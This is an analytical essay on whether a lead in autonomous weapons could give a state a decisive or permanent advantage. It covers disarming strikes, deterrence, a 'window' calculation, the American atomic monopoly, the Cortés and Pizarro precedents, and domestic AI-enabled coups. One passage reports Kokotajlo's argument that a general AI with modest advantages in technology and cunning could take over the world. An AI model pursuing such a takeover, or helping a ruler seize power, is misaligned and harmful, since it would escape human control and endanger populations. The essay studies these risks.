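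Launchers that the attacker doesn't know about are a bigger problem. If the rival has 53 launchers and the attacker has counted 50, destroying every known target still leaves three. Even a one in five chance of having missed any would cut the 61 percent chance of success to 48 percent. The attacker would need a reliable count before striking, and Iran again shows how hard that is to get. *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reported that in late March 2026, a month into the war, the United States could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles and thought another third were probably damaged or buried. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reported that American officials have also found it difficult to track exactly how many Iran has.

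Some people think that the strike would not have to destroy every weapon. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute between academics and American officials. Most of the academics hold that even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would be devastating, while the officials have tried to limit the damage an enemy could do. A government that expected to lose two cities rather than twenty might make more believable threats. But it would have to value the terms it wanted more than those two cities, and the rival would have to believe that it did.

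### Why experts disagree

Lieber and Press expect the most powerful countries to keep nuclear arsenals that can survive an attack, and weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle to do so. Their argument therefore supports a possible decisive advantage over North Korea much more than one over Russia. They also give AI only a supporting role, alongside accurate weapons, better sensors and cyber operations.

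Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If the interceptor's price falls to $100,000 and the missile's does not, the leader can outbuild its rival. But much of this saving would come from AI that does the work of engineers, lawyers and managers across a whole industry, which is far from narrow. Without that AI, the price of satellites and underwater drones would stay close to what human engineers can achieve, so the forecast is weak evidence about what autonomous weapons could do alone.

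His argument also depends on how quickly the rival can respond with cheap countermeasures. Netting, decoys and extra trucks don't require an AI industry, and a $100,000 interceptor may still be a bad purchase if a decoy costs $10,000. Edward Geist's fog-of-war machine could also help the rival, since it would be at least as useful for hiding missiles as for hiding tanks. At a workshop that Geist and Lohn describe, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. A second group, which included a leading specialist in AI-generated fakes, disagreed because it expected that states could fool the tracking software.

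Lalwani and Winter-Levy think deterrence will probably hold, but they allow for dangerous periods in which one side improves faster than the other adapts. A rival can see thousands of new satellites going up, but it might not notice if its enemy's software suddenly became much better at reading images the enemy already had. An unnoticed improvement of this kind is the most plausible route to a surprise. Narrow software could be enough to produce it, though the attacker would still need weapons close enough to strike.

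### How the rival could reply

A state that fears for its arsenal can build more launchers and decoys, send more submarines to sea, or keep them in waters its own navy protects. It can also prepare for the loss of its leaders and communications. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass launch authority to lower commanders.

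Autonomous weapons can also help guarantee retaliation. Geist and Lohn discuss Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean by itself and destroy a coastal city. Outsiders disagree about how close it is to deployment. If it works, it makes missile defence less valuable, because no interceptor in orbit can stop it.

A quicker and more dangerous response is for a government to keep its missiles on higher alert and fire them as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Geist and Lohn think that Russia has moved in this direction because it no longer trusts its mobile launchers to survive. The danger is that a false alarm could trigger a launch. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely indicated an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was an error.

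The rival might also use nuclear weapons early in a conventional war. Defense Priorities describes a worry that smaller nuclear states will "go early and go massively" because they expect to lose their weapons if they wait. Swarms could cause this fear even if no one intended a disarming strike. Drones sent to destroy air-defence radars might also hit radars that warn of nuclear attack, and a swarm gathering near the border might look like the start of a hunt for launchers. Horowitz notes that fear of a very fast defeat could push leaders towards launching on warning or authorising commanders in advance to fire, though he adds that nuclear states already plan for conventional defeat.

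Geist and Lohn argue that a capability can have these effects even if it doesn't work, as long as the rival believes that it might. They suggest agreements not to station weapons within a certain distance of mobile launchers, which would lengthen the weapons' flight time and restore some of the launchers' safety. Inspectors could check for missile batteries and air bases more easily than for drones hidden in trucks.

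### Gains too small for a nuclear reply

Nuclear weapons may also protect less than the argument so far suggests. A threat to destroy cities is believable when a state is about to be conquered, but much less so when it has lost only an uninhabited island or 200 drones. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a small conventional one, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox.

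Recent wars support this. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, yet it occupied part of Russia's Kursk region for months without provoking a nuclear strike. Iran has repeatedly fired missiles at Israel, which almost certainly has nuclear weapons. Neither attacker threatened the other state's existence, and both nuclear powers could respond with conventional forces.

A lead in autonomous weapons could make such limited attacks more attractive. The attacker would risk fewer of its own soldiers, and it could stop after each small gain and dare its rival to escalate. Several gains might add up to something the rival would never have conceded at once. But nobody knows exactly how much a government will tolerate, perhaps not even the government itself. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* argues that a nuclear stalemate only appears to limit escalation, and that small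 attacks between nuclear powers raise the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion.

A nuclear power's allies are the most exposed. During the Cold War, many Europeans doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, reckoned that American retaliation needed only 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians, but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. The same doubt applies to Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons and no formal American promise to defend it. To conquer the island, China would need a conventional lead large enough to defeat Taiwan and convince Washington that it would lose too much by intervening, but it would not need to find any American submarines.

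## Whether a short lead could be made permanent

A lead in autonomous weapons might last only a few years, but that might be long enough to make it permanent. A state could use the lead at once to defeat its rivals and then forbid them to build such weapons, which would leave nobody to catch up.

### The window

This plan depends on timing. The leader has a window in which it can fight with the advantage still intact:

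window = time until rivals copy or counter the weapon, whichever comes first − time the leader still needs to build up its force

Both times run from the day the rivals learn about the weapon, and the whole war has to fit inside the window. Suppose rivals need two years to copy a new weapon but only 6 months to find a countermeasure, and the leader needs 12 months to build enough of the weapons to win:

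6 − 12 = −6 months

There is no window, because the countermeasure arrives six months before the force is ready. Now suppose the leader has already built the entire force in secret:

6 − 0 = 6 months

A six-month lead is long enough to win some wars. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, and Azerbaijan won the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war in 44 days. It would not have been long enough for Ethiopia's two-year war in Tigray, and the United States still had no settlement with Iran nine months after attacking it. A leading country with several rivals would have to defeat all of them within the same six months, because the first war would reveal the weapon to everyone. If any rival had nuclear weapons, the leading country would also have to prevent nuclear retaliation.

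Secrecy might also last for only part of the build-up. If the leader works for m months before its rivals find out, it still needs 12 − m months:

window = 6 − (12 − m) = m − 6

A three-month war would then require nine months of secrecy. The result depends heavily on how quickly the rival reacts. Armies in Ukraine have taken three months to a year to respond to new drones, but they were already at war. A rival at peace might waste years, as the United States did before it built its own version of the Shahed.

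### Hiding a force and keeping it ready

At its present rate, Russia's main drone factory would take about 18 months to build a stockpile of 100,000 long-range drones. Satellite images would show the factory, suppliers would notice the engine orders, and thousands of workers would know what they were making.

A state could more easily hide only the software, much as Ukraine hid its test of ten autonomous quadcopters. It could build piloted drones in the open and then, shortly before the attack, install a program that selects targets. Rivals would see the drones and could prepare guns, nets and interceptors, but they would not expect thousands to attack at once without pilots.

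Testing ten quadcopters would reveal little about how 10,000 would perform. A full rehearsal would be hard to hide, but without one the leading state would discover its force's faults during the war. Even a rehearsal could not show how well the software would work against the rival's latest camouflage. The stockpile would also age. The leading state could update the software in its older drones, but faster interceptors might have made their airframes obsolete.

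Winning the war would not make the lead permanent unless the winner could also keep others from rearming. Turchin's "Narrow AI Nanny" would do this through worldwide surveillance. Suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance that some state evades the ban and builds a force of its own:

chance that the ban lasts 20 years = 0.95²⁰ = about 36%

At 1 percent a year, the chance rises to 82 percent. Cheap drones made from civilian parts would probably be harder to police than nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large plants.

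### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had the only atomic bombs in the world from July 1945 until August 1949. It never used them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, although some American officers wanted to.

In a 1947 report on the air war against Japan, General Orvil Anderson argued that an enemy who builds a force intended to destroy the United States has already committed an act of war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces this idea through the American military. In a secret memo of April 1948, Admiral Ralph Ofstie urged a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, led by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that the country change its definition of aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought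 President Harry Truman should consider this, so they bracketed the relevant paragraphs in the report they sent him.

Truman never adopted the policy. He later wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman was deeply hostile to nuclear weapons, despite his reputation for defending their use. Truman had also given the bombs to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and the military was still trying to get them back in 1948 (Wellerstein 2025).

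The United States had few atomic bombs at first. According to figures that the Department of Energy (1993) declassified, it had 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. These numbers were so secret that Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law on atomic energy, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes him as saying that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. A government can therefore hide the size of an arsenal even from most of its own legislators. But the secrecy also hid how weak the American arsenal was, which made it harder for the public to judge the case for war.

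The military's own studies suggested that the bombs would not be enough. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon examined an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but not to break the population's will, and warned that the bombing might unite people behind their government. American planners still expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The United States and its allies would then have had to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, as they had against Germany.

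The Soviet Union caught up through an enormous effort. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria in charge of a crash programme, which also benefited from spies inside the American project. Its first test, on 29 August 1949, came 20 months later than the Soviet government had planned but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. A country in the lead has to estimate how long its lead will last, and an American president who relied on the CIA's estimate and planned to attack just before the Soviet bomb was ready would have waited too long.

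By the window test, the four-year American nuclear monopoly left a window of only roughly a year. The United States did not have one bomb for each of the 70 cities until some time between its 1948 and 1949 counts, so the build-up took more than half of the four years. American planners expected a war that would last longer than the remaining window. The Soviet Union also had a countermeasure from the start, since its army could occupy Western Europe.

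Threats did not work much better. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, American officials hoped the bomb would make the Soviet side more willing to compromise, but Stalin became more stubborn because he feared that concessions would look weak and invite more pressure. The Soviet Union also rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control but would have kept its bombs until every part of the system was working.

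Some of the loudest calls for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said that Americans should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the argument that America should act quickly because its effective superiority would never be greater. The United States had 299 atomic bombs that year, while American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with 10 to 20 by mid-year, according to the National Security Council's *Excerpts from NSC-68*.

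The government had already rejected the idea in April. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy, concluded that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender and would lead to a long war that ruined Western Europe. It also called a surprise attack "morally corrosive" and doubted that the United States could create a stable international order after such a war. This doubt applies to any attempt to make a lead permanent, because the winner has to govern or supervise the losers for as long as the lead is supposed to last.

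The United States later regained a lead with the hydrogen bomb, which it first tested in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate design nine months later and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) writes that the Soviet Union eventually matched every such advance, so American superiority "could never be sustained or taken advantage of".

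These events are good evidence that a state can have an unmatched weapon and still be unable or unwilling to exploit it, but weaker evidence about what another government would do. A ruler who cared less about world opinion, had no allies in the path of the enemy's army and had stockpiled the weapon before revealing it would have faced fewer of Truman's difficulties.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

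Other cases suggest that even a small technical lead can bring lasting conquest. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three campaigns in which a few hundred to about a thousand Europeans defeated far larger powers within a few years.

Spain ruled Mexico and Peru for about three centuries after conquering them, far longer than any lead in guns or steel would have lasted against a European rival. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he captured Tenochtitlán, the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took its emperor hostage and used him to issue orders. From 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, usually commanding about a thousand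 Portuguese soldiers. Several of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. The conquerors also had more experience of overseas conquest, and they were better at making alliances, breaking promises and judging what their opponents would tolerate. He concludes that an AI with modest advantages in technology and cunning might take over the world. That AI would be general. A narrow system, such as a drone that recognises vehicles, cannot negotiate with an enemy's discontented allies, so its owner would have to handle the diplomacy.

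Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with all of Cortés's equipment, and expert training in its use, would have taken over Mexico. If he is right, a state whose only advantage was better weapons could not expect to repeat Cortés's success.

Critics, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was the main cause of the Spanish conquests. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro and killed the emperor and his heir, which set off a civil war. It also struck Tenochtitlán before the final siege. Barnett pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. He attributed this to Africans' existing immunity to the diseases Europeans carried.

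Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had reduced the strength of both empires by 90 percent, they would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. He also noted that plague played no part in Afonso's victories. He added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books. Barnett answered the 90 percent argument by saying that a society that loses most of its people and leaders may lose nearly all its ability to organise resistance. That seems right in general, but many of the deaths came in later epidemics, after the Spaniards had won. Disease may therefore be a better explanation for why the conquests lasted than for why they succeeded.

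Local allies are a more serious problem for the comparison. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlán with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. Much of the war was a revolt against the Aztecs by people who resented their rule. The Spaniards later betrayed these allies and took control of the whole region. A modern state could also exploit its enemy's divisions, but that would be a political advantage rather than one its drones provided.

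Neither empire could copy the Spaniards' advantages either, since neither had horses or could make steel or gunpowder. Modern rivals, by contrast, can buy motors and chips within weeks. The Incas did begin to find countermeasures, and they wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements in the rebellion of 1536, but by then Pizarro's men held the capital and had Inca allies. Spain never completed its conquest of southern Chile, where the Mapuche adopted Spanish horses within a few decades.

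Afonso's case is the most relevant because his opponents were much closer to his own level. He won less than the others. Portugal held a chain of ports, some for centuries, but did not conquer the large states inland. His attack on Aden failed in 1513, so Portugal never fully closed the Red Sea trade route. His modest lead was not enough to dictate terms to the Ottomans or Persia.

### Autonomous force at home

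A ruler who turns autonomous weapons on the population has a much easier task. Citizens have no air defences and no arms industry that could copy the weapons. The ruler also doesn't need to hide the build-up, because the government can buy the weapons openly for national defence. The advantage could therefore last as long as the ruler kept control of the weapons.

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their violence. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German forces sent to stop them did not fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991 elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and a coup collapsed. An autonomous weapon that attacks whatever its software recognises as a target cannot refuse, so a ruler might need the consent of only a few technicians and commanders.

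The economist Noah Smith argues in Asia Times that citizens would also lose the power to resist that guns gave them. A farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could kill a knight who had trained all his life, and cheap rifles later let guerrillas defy the strongest states. Smith predicted in 2013 that autonomous drones would one day cost less than infantry at any scale and could drive gunmen out of buildings and jungles. He admits that he has no military expertise, and the armies in Ukraine still use infantry alongside drones. But drones could become cheaper than infantry for fighting lightly armed rebels well before they do for fighting an army.

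Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, studies how AI could help someone seize power in the first place. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) discusses coups by companies and by heads of government whose AI systems are loyal only to them, and says the danger could be comparable to that of AI pursuing its own goals. Some of these coups would need general AI to replace officials and planners, but a coup using narrow AI would only need machines to replace enough of the soldiers and police who might refuse an order.

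The difference this makes depends on how often soldiers' refusal to obey stops a ruler now. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government removed him, and his army advanced into the city under other officers. The troops sent to clear the protests killed at least several hundred people. Replacing soldiers with machines helps a ruler little if the troops are already reliable, and helps most where soldiers come from the same towns and families as the people they would have to shoot.

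Those soldiers may also expect to lose their power, which would give them a strong reason to remove the ruler while the machines are few and the army still can. A ruler could reduce this risk by giving the weapons first to a loyal guard. Legislatures and courts could try to stop the ruler by dividing control of the weapons among several institutions, or by requiring software that refuses unlawful orders. However, a narrow program would have great difficulty telling a lawful order from an unlawful one, and AXRP's discussion of AI that is loyal to the law covers its drawbacks as well as its benefits.

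Citizens also have some means of defence. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, resistance groups turned commercial drones into small bombers and used them to help capture army bases. The army responded with more drones and jammers, and later recovered some of the territory it had lost. A government that controls its borders can restrict imports of motors and batteries, but a neighbouring country may still supply the rebels. Ethiopia's drones already need far fewer people than an infantry attack, but they did not end the insurgency in Amhara.

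Ruling by fear also has limits. A drone can clear a square, but it cannot make people run a power station or teach in a school. A general strike could hurt a ruler who depends on taxes much more than one who lives on oil revenue. Narrow software also has trouble telling a protester from someone on the way to work. A ruler could ignore the difference and terrorise everyone, or choose targets using phone records and face recognition, but would then need informers and police to check the results.

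The people who maintain the weapons would become very powerful. A soldier who refuses to fire takes only one rifle out of use, but an engineer who controls the software might be able to disable every drone at once or hand control of them to someone else. Since 1945, insiders have overthrown many more dictators than crowds have, and weapons that anyone with the codes can control would give insiders a reason to attempt a coup.
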